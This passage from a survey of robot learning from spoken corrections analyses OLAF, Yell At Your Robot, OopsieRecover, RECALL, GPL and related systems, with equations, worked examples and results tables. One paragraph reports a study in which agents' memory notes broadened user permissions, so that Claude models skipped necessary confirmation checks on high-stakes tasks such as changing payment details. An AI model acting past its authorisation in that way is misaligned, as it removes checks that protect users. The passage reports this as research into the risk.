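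People noticed faults that were hard to see in camera images, such as a gripper letting go slightly too far above a surface. They also gave physical advice, such as closing the gripper slowly so that a baseball wouldn't slip. But π0.5 and Code as Policies had no corrected practice runs, and the researchers didn't test ARCHITECT without corrections. The benchmark also doesn't separate the effect of the library from the effect of the program the expert had already helped to fix.

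A study with six participants tested transfer more directly. Each participant corrected the robot as it placed a cup upright on a table, and the robot then had to place a pasta box upright on a shelf. On the second task, the robot needed an average of 4.67 corrections with an empty library and 0.83 with the library from the participant's own cup session (*p* = 0.036). Three participants gave no corrections when the robot had the library from their cup session.

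The robot also attempted the second task without help from the participant. With an empty library, it failed for all six participants; with the cup lessons, it succeeded for four. This comparison is cleaner because participants' improvement at giving corrections could not have affected it. But the sample is small, and four changes in the same direction give *p* = 0.125 on a two-sided sign test, so chance remains a reasonable explanation.

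The robot succeeded with the box for all three participants who had given at least two corrections on the cup, and for one of the three who had given a single correction. The researchers suggest that more corrections produce a more general skill. They also point to noise in the software that proposes grasps. If the robot happens to grasp the cup well, nobody corrects the grasp, so the library contains no grasp correction to use when the robot grasps the box badly.

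The study deliberately used two similar tasks, both of which require a secure grip, a sufficient lift and a gentle landing. Each library held lessons from only one person and one task. The results therefore support transfer between similar tasks, but the study didn't test what happens when ARCHITECT loads hundreds of lessons from a whole household.

### When generalising removes the condition

MEMO and ARCHITECT deliberately broaden corrections. Much of the detail they remove is incidental, such as the coordinates of one toaster, but a detail can also be the reason for the correction. Someone unpacking groceries might say, "Don't close the fridge, I'm still putting the shopping away." Paraphrased to apply to many tasks, this could become "Do not close the fridge after putting food in it." If stored under CLOSE(fridge), that rule would be an exact match the next time the robot should close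 the fridge.

MEMO's instructions for merging entries do little to prevent this. They require the model to keep "all dos and don'ts" and every feature of the motion, but don't mention the circumstances in which the advice applies. A merged entry would keep the "don't" about the fridge but could omit the detail about the shopping.

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of loss in software agents in *The Memory Trap*. Suppose an action is right in situation *c*₀ and harmful elsewhere. If a note includes *c*₀ as a condition, an agent that follows it exactly does no harm. If the note omits the condition, the agent acts wrongly in every other situation, which happens with probability *P*(*x* ≠ *c*₀), where *x* is the agent's current situation. Repeating the original task would not reveal the problem, because the action is still correct there.

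In their experiments, users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, and the agents wrote notes for later sessions. Of 599 notes rated on a five-level scale of how much they permitted, 93% permitted more than the user's instruction did. The researchers then gave two Claude models high-stakes tasks, such as changing payment details. With the notes, the models acted without a necessary check in 35% to 81% of episodes, depending on the model and type of task, compared with less than 1% without memory.

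Storing the original conversation instead of a note reduced the damage but did not eliminate it, with rates of 10% to 60%. A robot could therefore keep a person's exact words and still apply them too widely. A note's breadth did not consistently predict how often the agent would act unsafely, so a person reading through the entries may miss the dangerous ones. These experiments tested permissions, not robot movements, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often MEMO or ARCHITECT would go wrong. However, the agents received their whole memory without a retrieval step, as ARCHITECT does.

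Telling a model to summarize accurately may not stop it from overgeneralizing. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared summaries of medical articles by language models and by experts. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries, and in a related test on abstracts, asking for accuracy did not help. The models were from early 2025 or earlier, and Claude models overgeneralized least.

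Merging many remarks can also lose an exception that appears in only one of them, a risk of consolidation noted in the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025). *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives an example from a simulated science laboratory, where a general rule about changing a substance's state favoured heat sources even though some tasks required freezing. *RoboRSI* (2026) instead keeps each correction as guidance on the skill responsible for the mistake. This would limit the correction to tasks that use that skill, though some skills serve many tasks.

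Neither the MEMO nor the ARCHITECT experiments measure how often a correction loses its condition, and neither include a task where the condition no longer holds. MEMO's pouring result shows that the wrong entries can do harm, but those entries may have been sound advice for a different task. Christie and colleagues could check for lost conditions by comparing each of their 224 remarks with the entry the model made from it. They could also ask the robot to put milk in the fridge after the shopping has been put away, and see whether it closes the door. To test ARCHITECT, the robot could place the pasta box on an open carton of eggs, where pressing down until it senses 5 newtons of force might be a mistake.

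## Relabeling the failed episode and retraining the policy: OLAF

DROC, MEMO and ARCHITECT keep corrections as text or code, which a language model has to read again before a later task. OLAF (Operation-relabeled Learning with Language Feedback), which Liu and colleagues presented at a workshop of the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning, instead uses corrections to retrain the policy.

In OLAF, a person watches the robot attempt a task, stops it when it looks unlikely to succeed, and types what it should have done. GPT-4 then picks the simple motion that best fits the correction, and the software adds that motion to the actions recorded in the two seconds before the stop. Roboticists call this step relabeling. Finally, the researchers retrain the policy on the relabeled attempts and the original demonstrations.

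The verbal correction can help only in later episodes, because the episode that prompted it ends unless the person also takes over the controls.

### Who supplies the right action

OLAF's policy learns by behaviour cloning, which means training it to reproduce the actions in recorded examples. The examples usually come from a competent person, so they include few of the situations that a robot's own mistakes lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how mistakes can compound as a result. If a policy errs with probability *ε* per step in situations like the demonstrated ones, its expected number of mistakes over *T* steps can reach *T*²*ε*, because one mistake can take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it keeps erring. With *ε* = 0.01 and 50 steps, that is 25 mistakes, compared with 0.5 if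 errors didn't compound.

In their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the policy runs and an expert labels each situation it encounters with the right action. The policy then trains on all the data collected so far, including these new labels, and the cycle repeats.

People are poor at this kind of labelling. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten students teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Policies trained on 60 demonstrations with a game controller succeeded about 60% of the time. Policies trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 of the robot's own attempts, which the students labelled from half-speed video, succeeded about 40% of the time. Some of the gap may come from the awkward positions the robot reached in its own attempts, which are harder to learn from.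 But when five of the students watched their own earlier demonstrations and tried to reproduce their steering as labels, the correlation between the two was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. *RoboCopilot* (2025) still describes such labelling as difficult for people, especially when the robot is handling objects.

Another solution is Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues' *HG-DAgger* (2018), in which a human expert takes full control when the system starts to go wrong and hands it back afterwards. This produces better labels, but the person needs controls and the skill to use them. With OLAF, the person only has to provide a sentence, from which GPT-4 works out the numerical labels.

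Liu and colleagues describe OLAF as an extension of DAgger with a language model in place of the expert. But DAgger's theoretical guarantee doesn't apply to OLAF, because it assumes labels for all the situations the policy visits and a number of rounds that grows with the length of the task. OLAF relabels a short stretch of each attempt, and its experiments used one round.

### The two seconds before the stop

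A person gives one verbal correction at the end of an attempt that may have lasted hundreds of steps, so OLAF needs a rule for which steps to treat as wrong. It relabels the last 15, because people need a moment to notice a mistake and react. The earlier steps stay in the training data unchanged, as acceptable behaviour.

The figure of 15 comes from Sirius, a system that Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) describe in *Robot Learning on the Job*. Their human operator took about two seconds on average to react, which is roughly 15 robot actions. Sirius learns from physical takeovers and sorts its training examples into four classes: demonstrations, takeovers, actions just before a takeover, and the robot's other actions. An example of class *c* receives the weight

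*w* = *P**(*c*) / *P*(*c*),

where *P*(*c*) is the share of the data in that class and *P**(*c*) the share the researchers want it to have. They set the share to one half for takeovers and zero for the actions just before them. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other actions make up the rest.

If the data consist of 30% demonstrations, 10% takeovers, 5% robot actions from the two seconds before a takeover, and 55% other robot actions, each takeover example gets a weight of 5 (0.5/0.1). Each demonstration gets a weight of 1, and each of the other robot actions gets about 0.36 (0.2/0.55). The actions just before a takeover get a weight of zero.

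Sirius therefore keeps the policy from copying the mistake but gives it no example of what the robot should have done instead. If a robot drops a can and a person takes over, the takeover shows how to pick the can up again. OLAF's relabeled window is supposed to show the robot keeping hold of the can.

A fixed window will sometimes cover the wrong actions. If the robot went off course five seconds before the stop, the first three seconds of the error stay in the data as good behaviour. If the person reacts at once, OLAF changes actions that were fine. Liu and colleagues report no test of other window lengths.

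### Relabeling one attempt

One of the tasks is to pick up a square nut by its handle and place it on a peg. In an example from the OLAF paper, the person types that the robot shouldn't close its gripper yet and "should move backwards to aim at the handle first".

GPT-4 first determines whether the remark is about the gripper. It is, and the gripper should stay open. GPT-4 then receives a description of the task's stages, the direction each coordinate represents, and the positions of the robot's hand and the objects. The hand is at (−7, 7, 97) and the handle is at (−16, 13, 83), with coordinates measured from back to front, left to right, and bottom to top. The handle is therefore 9 units behind the hand, 6 to its right and 14 below it.

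The prompt lists eight motions. Six move the hand 20 units forward, backward, left, right, up or down, and two turn it in opposite directions. GPT-4 chooses 20 units backward. Moving down would have been just as defensible from the positions alone, since the largest gap is in height, so the remark gives GPT-4 information that the positions don't. GPT-4's explanation wrongly puts the handle to the hand's left, but this did no harm because the person had named the direction. If the person had only said to aim at the handle, GPT-4 would have had to work out the direction itself.

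The software then changes the recorded actions:

*â*ₜ = *a*ₜ + *δ*, for the 15 steps before the stop.

Here *a*ₜ is what the robot did at step *t*, *δ* is the chosen motion and *â*ₜ is the new label. On the scale of the robot's commands, *δ* has size 0.2, about as large as a typical action. The person asked for backward motion. If the hand had been moving forward at 0.1, the new label would have it move backward at 0.1. If it had been moving forward at 0.3, the label would still have it move forward, only more slowly, and the policy wouldn't learn backward motion from this example.

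Liu and colleagues tried other ways of producing labels for the nut task. A policy trained on the unchanged attempts succeeded 41.0% of the time. Having GPT-4 write the whole action raised this to 49.3%, having it edit the recorded action to 52.0%, and replacing the recorded action with one of the simple motions to 54.0%. Adding the simple motion to the recorded action gave 59.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a short list of choices leaves GPT-4 less room for error, and that a correction inherently modifies what the robot was already doing. Querying GPT-4 separately for each of the 15 steps gave a similar success rate, 60.7%, but took about 15 times as many calls.

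### Tying the words to what the robot saw

The policy never receives the remark. Its input is a short history of images from two cameras, one of them on the robot's wrist, along with readings of the arm's own position. Retraining adjusts the weights to maximise

E[log *π*(*a* | *h*)],

the average log-probability that the policy *π* assigns to the labelled action *a* after the history *h*. "Move backwards" therefore becomes 15 examples that pair images of the hand and the handle with a push backward.

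This pairing is Liu and colleagues' main argument for changing weights instead of storing text. A stored correction such as "Move to the left" is safe only if someone also records where it applies, whereas in OLAF's training data the images supply that condition. A camera image of the open fridge would show the shopping bags that MEMO's paraphrase could leave out.

However, images capture only conditions that a camera can see, so they don't show whether a preference belongs to one member of the household or to everyone. The network also has to learn which part of the scene mattered. After one correction, "move left when the scene looks like this" fits the data as well as "move towards the goal", and only examples with the goal elsewhere can distinguish the two. *OopsieRecover* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that treat corrections as extra training examples for generalizing only if people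 have given enough corrections in similar situations.

Speed is another reason to store corrections in the policy's weights. A policy network like OLAF's chooses an action in under a tenth of a second. A call to a language model took one to five seconds at the time, so a robot that made one at every step would move haltingly. OLAF calls GPT-4 only after the robot's attempts and before training. But the person has to wait for a correction to take effect, because each training run consisted of half a million updates to the network.

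### Results with remarks alone

Liu and colleagues tested OLAF on four simulated tasks: moving a can, threading, the square nut and a coffee machine. For each task, they trained a policy on 50 demonstrations and then collected 100 attempts with corrections, although the paper's appendix lists 50 attempts. A computer science undergraduate with no robotics experience wrote all the corrections. The comparison policy, called self-imitation, was trained on the same demonstrations and attempts without relabeling, so its training data included the robot's mistakes.

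They also varied what GPT-4 received. A detailed remark gives a direction, such as "Move toward to the left to grasp the cup", while a short one only names the aim, such as "Move closer to the cup". In a third version, GPT-4 received no remark and chose a motion based on the task description and the positions. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds.

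| Task | Self-imitation | Relabeling, no remark | Short remark | Detailed remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | 73.6 | 81.3 | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| Threading | 53.3 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 60.5 |
| Square nut | 41.0 | 44.0 | 48.7 | 59.0 |
| Coffee machine | 16.0 | 45.3 | 47.3 | 51.0 |
| Average | 46.0 | 55.4 | 57.4 | 63.8 |

The researchers tested each policy at ten points during training, with 50 trials each time, and used the best result. This makes every figure somewhat optimistic, but the bias applies to all versions alike.

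### How much the remark contributed

With detailed remarks, the average gain over self-imitation is

(11.0 + 7.2 + 18.0 + 35.0) / 4 = 17.8 points.

Without any remark, it is

(7.7 − 2.3 + 3.0 + 29.3) / 4 = 9.4 points.

The person's words therefore account for about 8.4 points, a little under half of the gain. Most of their benefit depends on the person naming the direction, since short remarks add only 2 points to what GPT-4 achieves without them. When the person does name the direction, GPT-4 does little more than translate it into the robot's coordinates.

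The coffee machine task skews these averages, because it accounts for 29.3 of the total 37.7 points gained without a remark across the four tasks. On the other three tasks, relabeling gains an average of 2.8 points without a remark and 12.1 with detailed remarks, so most of the gain there comes from the remarks.

In the version without remarks, a person still stopped the robot, and the system used the moment of the stop to identify which actions to change. Some of the 9.4-point gain may therefore come from no longer copying those actions, rather than from GPT-4's understanding of the tasks. Sirius shows how to test this, by dropping the two seconds and training on the rest, but Liu and colleagues didn't run that comparison with remarks alone.

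They also don't report how well the policies performed before the corrected attempts, and self-imitation may have made them worse. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) found that adding a robot's own past actions to the training data often lowers success. On one version of a simulated square-nut task, a policy trained on human-style corrections succeeded 90.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for one that also copied all the robot's own actions. If something similar happened with OLAF's coffee machine, part of the rise from 16% to 51% undoes damage caused by the comparison method.

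### When a person can also take over

Liu and colleagues repeated the simulated tests after adding physical takeovers to the training data, which a doctoral student with robotics experience performed with a handheld controller. Even without relabeling, the takeovers raised average success to 81.3%, compared with the 63.8% that OLAF reached with words alone. Someone who can control the robot will therefore usually teach it more by taking over than by correcting it verbally.

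Relabeling still helped when takeovers were available, though less. OLAF averaged 86.0%, with the largest gain on the square nut, from 66.6% to 76.3%. Sirius, which uses no language corrections, averaged 87.4%, so giving takeovers extra weight and discarding the two seconds worked about as well as relabeling them. Combining OLAF with Sirius gave 88.3%, less than a point above Sirius alone. Liu and colleagues attribute the small difference to Sirius's weighting, which reduces the influence of the two seconds that OLAF relabels.

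The tests on a real arm also used both takeovers and detailed remarks, with 40 demonstrations and 80 corrected attempts per task. Success at putting a can and a packet of popcorn into a bin rose from 12 to 25 of 34 trials (35.3% to 73.5%). Success at putting a can in a drawer and a box of chocolates in a basket rose from 18 to 24 of 34 (52.9% to 70.6%).

The first difference is too large to be explained by chance in the trials, but the second could be. Both come from a single training run per method, and in simulation, results for the same method sometimes varied by several points between runs. The comparison policy again copied the robot's mistakes. Liu and colleagues observed that it would keep an action that released an object too early and then repeat the drop. This supports their explanation of how relabeling helps, but they tested neither Sirius nor relabeling without remarks on the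 real arm, so we don't know how much the words contributed there.

### The same task, many remarks

OLAF gives good evidence that corrections persist. The trained policies started new episodes without any reminder, and the same relabeling procedure produced better policies with detailed remarks than without them. Retraining that caused more failures than it fixed, as Kwon and colleagues' replayed push did with the microwave, would also lower the success rate.

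However, the experiments measure the combined effect of a batch of corrections. A hundred corrections change up to 1,500 recorded actions, and the experiments don't show what any single correction did, or whether a robot would avoid a mistake after being corrected once.

The experiments don't test transfer between tasks either. Each task had its own policy, which the researchers tested on the task it had received corrections for, so a correction about the can could neither help nor harm the policy for the coffee machine. If one network handled all the tasks, it could do either. A correction about letting go of a can might then affect how the robot puts down a mug.

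OLAF's prompts also restrict what a person can usefully say. GPT-4 received object positions as text. The positions came directly from the simulator in the simulated tasks and from pose-estimation software on the real arm. Somebody had to write a description of each task. The candidate motions cover moving and turning the hand, and opening or closing the gripper, so none of them corresponds to "squeeze more gently".

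OLAF was tested with only one round of updating, so there is also no evidence about what happens to earlier lessons in later rounds. A retrained robot makes different mistakes, which prompt new corrections, and some of these may conflict with older ones. OLAF would train on the old and new examples together, without first resolving the conflicts.

### Labels that the robot never tried

OLAF doesn't check whether a relabeled action would have worked. GPT-4 picks a direction, the software adds a fixed amount in that direction, and the policy learns to reproduce the resulting action as exactly as it can. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that such exact imitation could make the policy less successful. They used later versions of a policy to relabel its earlier attempts, and kept only the labels on which several versions agreed. On the square-nut task, imitating these labels exactly lowered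 success to 65.0%, from 90.8% with corrections alone.

Their alternative, SeRA, accepts a range of actions around each new label. If *a*⁻ is the old action and *a*⁺ the new label, SeRA trains the policy towards any action *a* for which

‖*a* − *a*⁺‖ ≤ ‖*a*⁺ − *a*⁻‖,

in other words, any action at least as close to the new label as the old action was. Success on the same task rose to 96.3%. For OLAF's nut, this would mean accepting anything within 0.2 of the new label. That seems a natural fit for a remark like "move backwards", which gives a direction but no distance. But SeRA's simulated teacher supplied exact actions and no words, and its labels came from the policy itself, which can reinforce its own errors over many rounds. GPT-4's labels in a single round don't carry that particular risk.

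*CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the actions and relabels the instruction. It starts with policies that can carry out single steps, such as turning on a stove, but stall partway through longer tasks. A vision-language model uses the camera images to choose the next step from a prepared list and prompts the policy with it. If the robot then completes the task, the software replaces these prompts with the original instruction and fine-tunes the policy on the successful attempt. The new data therefore contains only actions that the robot carried out while completing the task.

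In kitchens the policy hadn't practised in, its success rate on 18 long tasks rose from 47.4% to 56.8% without coaching during the test. Training on the same amount of data from the policy's own uncoached successes gave 51.9%. This is evidence of transfer to new scenes, which OLAF's experiments don't provide, but the tasks were the same and no person gave corrections.

The two methods suit different mistakes. CoachSI can't help a robot whose hand keeps stopping a few centimetres short of a handle, because no instruction on its list would produce the missing motion. OLAF can correct that motion, but its list of small movements is poorly suited to telling a robot it has skipped a step. For mistakes like skipped steps, researchers have also used people's spoken corrections to fine-tune a separate layer that issues language commands to the policy.

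## Retraining larger policies from spoken corrections: Yell At Your Robot and OopsieRecover

In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a layer of this kind for a two-armed robot. The layer is a network called the high-level policy. Every four seconds, it uses camera images from the last few seconds to pick a short command from its training data, such as "pick up the sponge". A second network, the low-level policy, turns the command and the current images into arm movements. If the robot makes a mistake, a person says "stop" and then gives a new command, such as "move to the left". The low-level policy immediately carries out that command instead of the high-level policy's choice.

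The software saves the person's command with the images leading up to it. After a session, the researchers fine-tune the high-level policy on these pairs, mixed with the original training data, so it learns to give the same command when the scene looks similar. They don't change the low-level policy's weights.

Yell At Your Robot uses the spoken correction itself as the training label, whereas OLAF needs GPT-4 to turn the correction into a new action. A person can therefore ask for anything the low-level policy can do, including "Use the sponge to open the bag wider," which matches none of OLAF's eight motions.

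As in OLAF, the network can infer when a correction applies only from the images, so one user's preference, such as "I want more M&M's in my trail mix bag", could end up applying to everyone.

### Results on three tasks

The robot had to pack a marker pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small ziploc bag, scoop ingredients into a bag to make trail mix, and wipe gummy bears off a plate. People with no background in computer science or robotics gave the corrections. Each evaluation had 20 trials. The gains are in percentage points, and each range covers the stages of a task.

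| Task | Success before correction | Gain with live corrections | Gain after fine-tuning | Spoken commands collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a bag | 65%, 20% and 0% for one, two and three items | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 | 2,028 |
| Making trail mix | 55%, 35% and 20% for one, two and three ingredients | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 | 292 |
| Cleaning a plate | 85% for picking up plate and sponge, 60% for wiping | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 | 348 |

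The fine-tuned robot worked without human help, so the corrections persisted. Before fine-tuning, the high-level policy rarely issued corrective commands, although its training data included them. Afterwards, it issued commands such as "open the gripper wider" before a second attempt at a grasp, or "wiggle" when an object caught on the bag. These commands link the higher success rates to what people had said.

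However, people gave 2,028 commands for the bag over three rounds of fine-tuning, using only 120 different wordings, so they repeated each one about 17 times on average. As with OLAF, it is still unclear how many times a person has to repeat a correction such as "wiggle" before the robot does it unprompted. Some of the smaller gains could also be luck, since a 15-point gain is three more successes in 20 trials.

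### Why the low-level policy sets the ceiling

Every movement comes from the low-level policy *π*_L. With images *o*, the robot's action follows

*π*_L(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*),

where *ℓ* is the person's command during a correction and the high-level policy's command the rest of the time. Fine-tuning changes only which *ℓ* the high-level policy picks. The best it can achieve is the success rate the robot would have with the right command at every moment, and a person giving live corrections comes close to supplying that.

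Success on the three-item bag started at zero and reached at most 50% with a person correcting the robot live. Shi and colleagues note that the fine-tuned policy had nearly caught up with live correction, and conclude that further progress has to come from a better low-level policy. Their figures support this for the bag and the plate. For trail mix, fine-tuning achieved at most about half the gain of live correction, so more corrections might still have helped.

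Before the robot could improve "purely from verbal feedback," its low-level policy also had to learn how to carry out corrections. The researchers watched early versions fail, noted the corrections they wished they could give, and recorded demonstrations of them by remote control. The bag task alone used 1,170 recordings.

Many policies can't make use of a good correction. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026), a model wrote corrections for failed attempts at four simulated tasks. With publicly released VLAs, these corrections rescued fewer attempts than simply trying again. The researchers checked 50 of the corrections by hand and found that 44 identified the cause of the failure and all 50 could be carried out, so bad advice doesn't explain the result.

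Spoken coaching can achieve more when the low-level policy is more general. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot managed part of the task alone and did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several such sessions, the company fine-tuned a high-level policy on the instructions, and the robot then did the task by itself. Although the task was new to the low-level policy, the company still had to coach the robot on the same task it tested.

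### OopsieRecover: turning a correction into a program

*OopsieRecover*, by Bahety, Peri and colleagues, keeps the VLA frozen instead of retraining it. It turns corrections into small programs that influence which of the VLA's proposed movements the robot carries out.

The input is a "semantic intervention", in which a person takes over the controls, as in HG-DAgger, but also explains the problem in their own words and labels the type of correction. For a mug about to hit part of a coffee machine, the type might be "avoid colliding with the steam handle". The person's words identify which aspect of the movement mattered, and the movement supplies the positions and distances that the words leave out.

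From these, a vision-language model writes what the paper calls a gated cost:

*C* = *g* × (*c* + *λt*).

The gate *g* is 1 when the correction is relevant and 0 otherwise. The term *c* measures how badly the robot violates the correction, *t* keeps it making progress on the task, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. For the mug, *g* might be 1 only near the machine, and *c* might grow as the mug approaches the handle.

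The model first picks out the objects that matter, here the mug and the handle, and other software tracks their positions in three dimensions before and during the takeover. The model uses these tracks and the person's explanation to write the program. The software then sets a threshold for the score, *g* × *c*, above which the robot should change course. The threshold is the lowest score recorded just before the takeover while the gate was open. For example, suppose *c* is the number of centimetres by which the mug has come inside a 10 cm safety margin. If the scores before the takeover were 2, 4 and 7, the threshold would be 2.

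The program must then pass two checks. The average score must be higher before the takeover than during it, and at least one score before the takeover must exceed the threshold. If the program fails either check, the model revises it, up to a fixed number of times.

In a new scene, the model finds the same objects again. Whenever the score passes the threshold, the software has the VLA propose several short movements, predicts where each would take the objects, and runs the one with the lowest cost. As in Yell At Your Robot, this limits performance because the software can only choose from the movements it is given. The researchers can add simple movements along each axis to give it more options. The programs don't represent contact forces, so "squeeze more gently" is as hard to express here as in OLAF.

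### How the threshold affects reach

The gate gives the correction an explicit condition, which MEMO's merged entries could lose. But the threshold rule favours applying corrections widely. If people give several corrections of the same type, the software uses the lowest score from any of them, so with the program unchanged, another correction can lower the threshold but never raise it. One nervous person who grabs the controls while the mug is still 9 cm away would make the robot more cautious from then on.

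The checks do little to counter this. Because the threshold is the lowest score before a takeover, some other score will nearly always exceed it, so the second check mostly confirms that the gate opened. The first check also compares the score before the takeover with the score after the person hands back control, if the recording continues that long. But it requires only that the average be lower afterward, so the score could stay above the threshold while the robot was doing nothing wrong. The software learns only from episodes in which somebody stepped in, so it has no examples of a robot passing close to the handle without anyone objecting.

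### What the researchers held out

The simulated tasks were placing a mug at a coffee machine, fitting a blender lid and starting a kettle, with five to eight corrections each. A real robot arm handled a croffle (a croissant cooked in a waffle iron), loaded a coffee pod and put an item on a shelf, with three to six corrections per task. The researchers tested three levels of difficulty: the exact starting position where they had collected a correction, the same scene with the objects moved, and a new scene with the objects moved.

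The paper's abstract also mentions novel objects and related tasks, but the experiments don't include a set of held-out objects or a task that received no corrections. A new kitchen may contain a different coffee machine, which would partly test new objects, but the researchers don't report separate results for that.

In simulation, with 50 attempts per method, OopsieRecover clearly outperformed every alternative at both levels where the objects had moved. The alternatives included the unmodified VLA (π0.5) and versions of it fine-tuned on the same takeovers, either directly or with OLAF's relabeling. Direct fine-tuning improved success by 40% from the original starting positions but didn't help from new ones. Relabeling generally did worse, because the model often chose inaccurate actions. OLAF's own experiments used far more corrections, so this result mainly shows that relabeling is a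 poor choice when there are only a handful of corrections.

With eight corrections on the mug task, OopsieRecover succeeded in 84% of 25 held-out arrangements, compared with 28% for direct fine-tuning. According to the paper's text, both methods received the same number of corrections in this comparison, but according to a caption, fine-tuning received three times as many.

On the real arm, the robot completed an average of 61.0% of a task's stages, against 35.1% with the next-best method. The share of attempts that fully succeeded could be lower. When the researchers moved the objects within a familiar scene, they found no statistically clear difference from the unmodified VLA.

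The most direct test of transfer between scenes used a single correction about the steam handle. In ten new scenes, the researchers steered the robot towards the handle by remote control, and the program detected the danger and prevented the collision every time. This is good evidence that one correction can carry over to scenes the person never saw. However, a program that interfered constantly would also have prevented all ten collisions. To rule this out, the researchers needed another ten trials in which the mug passed the handle at a safe distance.

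The experiments also don't isolate the effect of language. People both demonstrated and explained the right movement, and the researchers didn't test the system without the explanations. One alternative, VLS, steers the VLA using only the task description. Its failures show that corrections matter, but the benefit could come from the demonstrations, the explanations or both.

### The two systems on the four tests

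| Test | Yell At Your Robot | OopsieRecover |
|---|---|---|
| Same task again | Yes, with no further remarks | Yes, from the corrected starting position and others |
| New object | Not tested | New positions and scenes, but no separate test of new objects |
| New task | Not tested | Not tested |
| Situation where the correction should not apply | Not tested | Not tested |

OopsieRecover provides stronger evidence of transfer because it worked in new scenes after a few corrections. For the effect of language itself, Yell At Your Robot is more informative because people used only speech in the correction stage of training.

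### What happens to tasks nobody corrected

Neither paper reports whether the robot got worse at tasks it had received no corrections on. When one network handles many tasks, retraining it on corrections for some tasks can change weights that the others depend on. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) measured this with demonstrations instead of spoken corrections. They took a VLA that could attempt ten simulated tasks and collected new demonstrations for five of them, each starting from a moment when the robot seemed likely to need help. They then fine-tuned the VLA in several ways and scored the five tasks with new demonstrations separately from the other five, with 250 attempts per group. The table gives the best version from each training run.

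| Training data | Five tasks with new demonstrations | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.0% | 87.6% |
| New demonstrations only | 0.4% | 56.4% |
| New demonstrations only, with much smaller updates | 34.4% | 91.2% |
| New demonstrations plus old data for the same five tasks | 42.8% | 83.6% |
| New demonstrations plus all old data | 49.2% | 95.6% |

Training on the new demonstrations alone ruined performance even on the tasks they were meant to improve. The demonstrations began partway through a task, so the robot may have lost the ability to start one. Smaller updates prevented the damage, but the robot learned little from them. Replay, which mixes in all the old data, worked best. The improvement on the other five tasks is less certain, because it almost disappeared (88.0%) when the researchers used a different method to choose where the demonstrations start.

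In the fourth row, overall success rose from 59.8% to 63.2% even though success on the other tasks fell by four points. That drop is small enough to be chance, but an average could mask a larger one in the same way, so the two groups need separate scores.

Given these results, forgetting may partly explain why direct fine-tuning did poorly from new starting positions in OopsieRecover's comparison. The paper describes training that version on the takeovers and doesn't mention any old data. Fine-tuning with replay could have been a stronger competitor. Yell At Your Robot does mix in the original data, and Tao and colleagues mix human demonstrations into CoachSI's training.

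*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when VLAs learned one task after another by reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from whether its own attempts succeed. The researchers attribute this partly to how reinforcement learning updates a policy and partly to the size of the pretrained models. Spoken corrections usually enter training as examples to imitate, so retraining on them may cause more forgetting.

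### Telling forgetting from carryover

A test on uncorrected tasks could also reveal unwanted carryover, if the researchers looked at how the robot failed. Suppose one high-level policy handled all three tasks in Yell At Your Robot, and people corrected only the bag packing. They might often say "shake the bag" to make room for the sponge. Making trail mix also involves an open ziploc bag, and carryover could lead the robot to shake that bag and spill the nuts. If the robot instead began to choose the wrong ingredient or skip the scoop, it would more likely have forgotten part of the task.

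The researchers would need to compare against a third policy, retrained for just as long on the original data alone. If both retrained policies got worse at making trail mix, the corrections wouldn't be to blame. *FlowCorrect* (2026) is a partial precedent for such a test. It adapts a policy using a few human corrections, though it doesn't describe them as spoken, and reports success both on hard cases and on situations the robot could already handle.

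OopsieRecover never changes the VLA's weights, so it can't make the VLA forget anything, and deleting a program removes its effect. But a correction can still interfere with a task it wasn't meant for. Someone could test this by leaving the steam-handle program running and asking the robot to wipe the handle with a cloth. If the gate depends on the mug's position, it should stay closed and let the robot clean the handle. If the program measures the distance from the gripper to the handle, the robot may keep steering away from it.

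## Learning in advance how to follow corrections: Guiding Policies with Language

OLAF and Yell At Your Robot retrain a policy after people have corrected it. Guiding Policies with Language (GPL), a meta-learning system that Co-Reyes and colleagues built in 2018, instead trains on practice tasks beforehand, and its weights stay fixed afterwards. GPL predates the large language models behind DROC and MEMO, so its network also had to learn what words such as "blue" and "left" mean.

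### Tasks with something left out

One of GPL's two simulated worlds is a building with six rooms, each behind a door of a different colour. The agent, a simulated robot on a grid, has to fetch an object from one room and take it to a coloured square in another. An instruction such as "Move green triangle to green square" doesn't specify which rooms these are in. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven patch of grid around it and can't see through closed doors, so it has to search or rely on corrections.

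Each task has five subgoals: enter the object's room, pick up the object, leave the room, enter the goal's room, and go to the square. After an attempt, a program finds the first subgoal the agent missed and gives it as the correction, such as "Enter the blue room".

In the other world, a gripper has to push one of three blocks to a target among five fixed blocks. The instruction "Move red block close to magenta block" gives the target's rough area but not its exact position. The corrections name a direction ("Move a little left"), a relation to another block ("Move closer to the pink block") or the block to push ("Touch the red block").

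### Training with an expert that knows the answer

For each training task, the researchers first used reinforcement learning to train an expert policy that could do it. GPL's network then attempted the task with only the instruction, and the expert labelled each situation the network encountered with the right action. Next, the program generated a correction, and the network tried again with the failed attempt and the correction as extra inputs. The expert labelled this attempt too, and the cycle repeated for up to five corrections.

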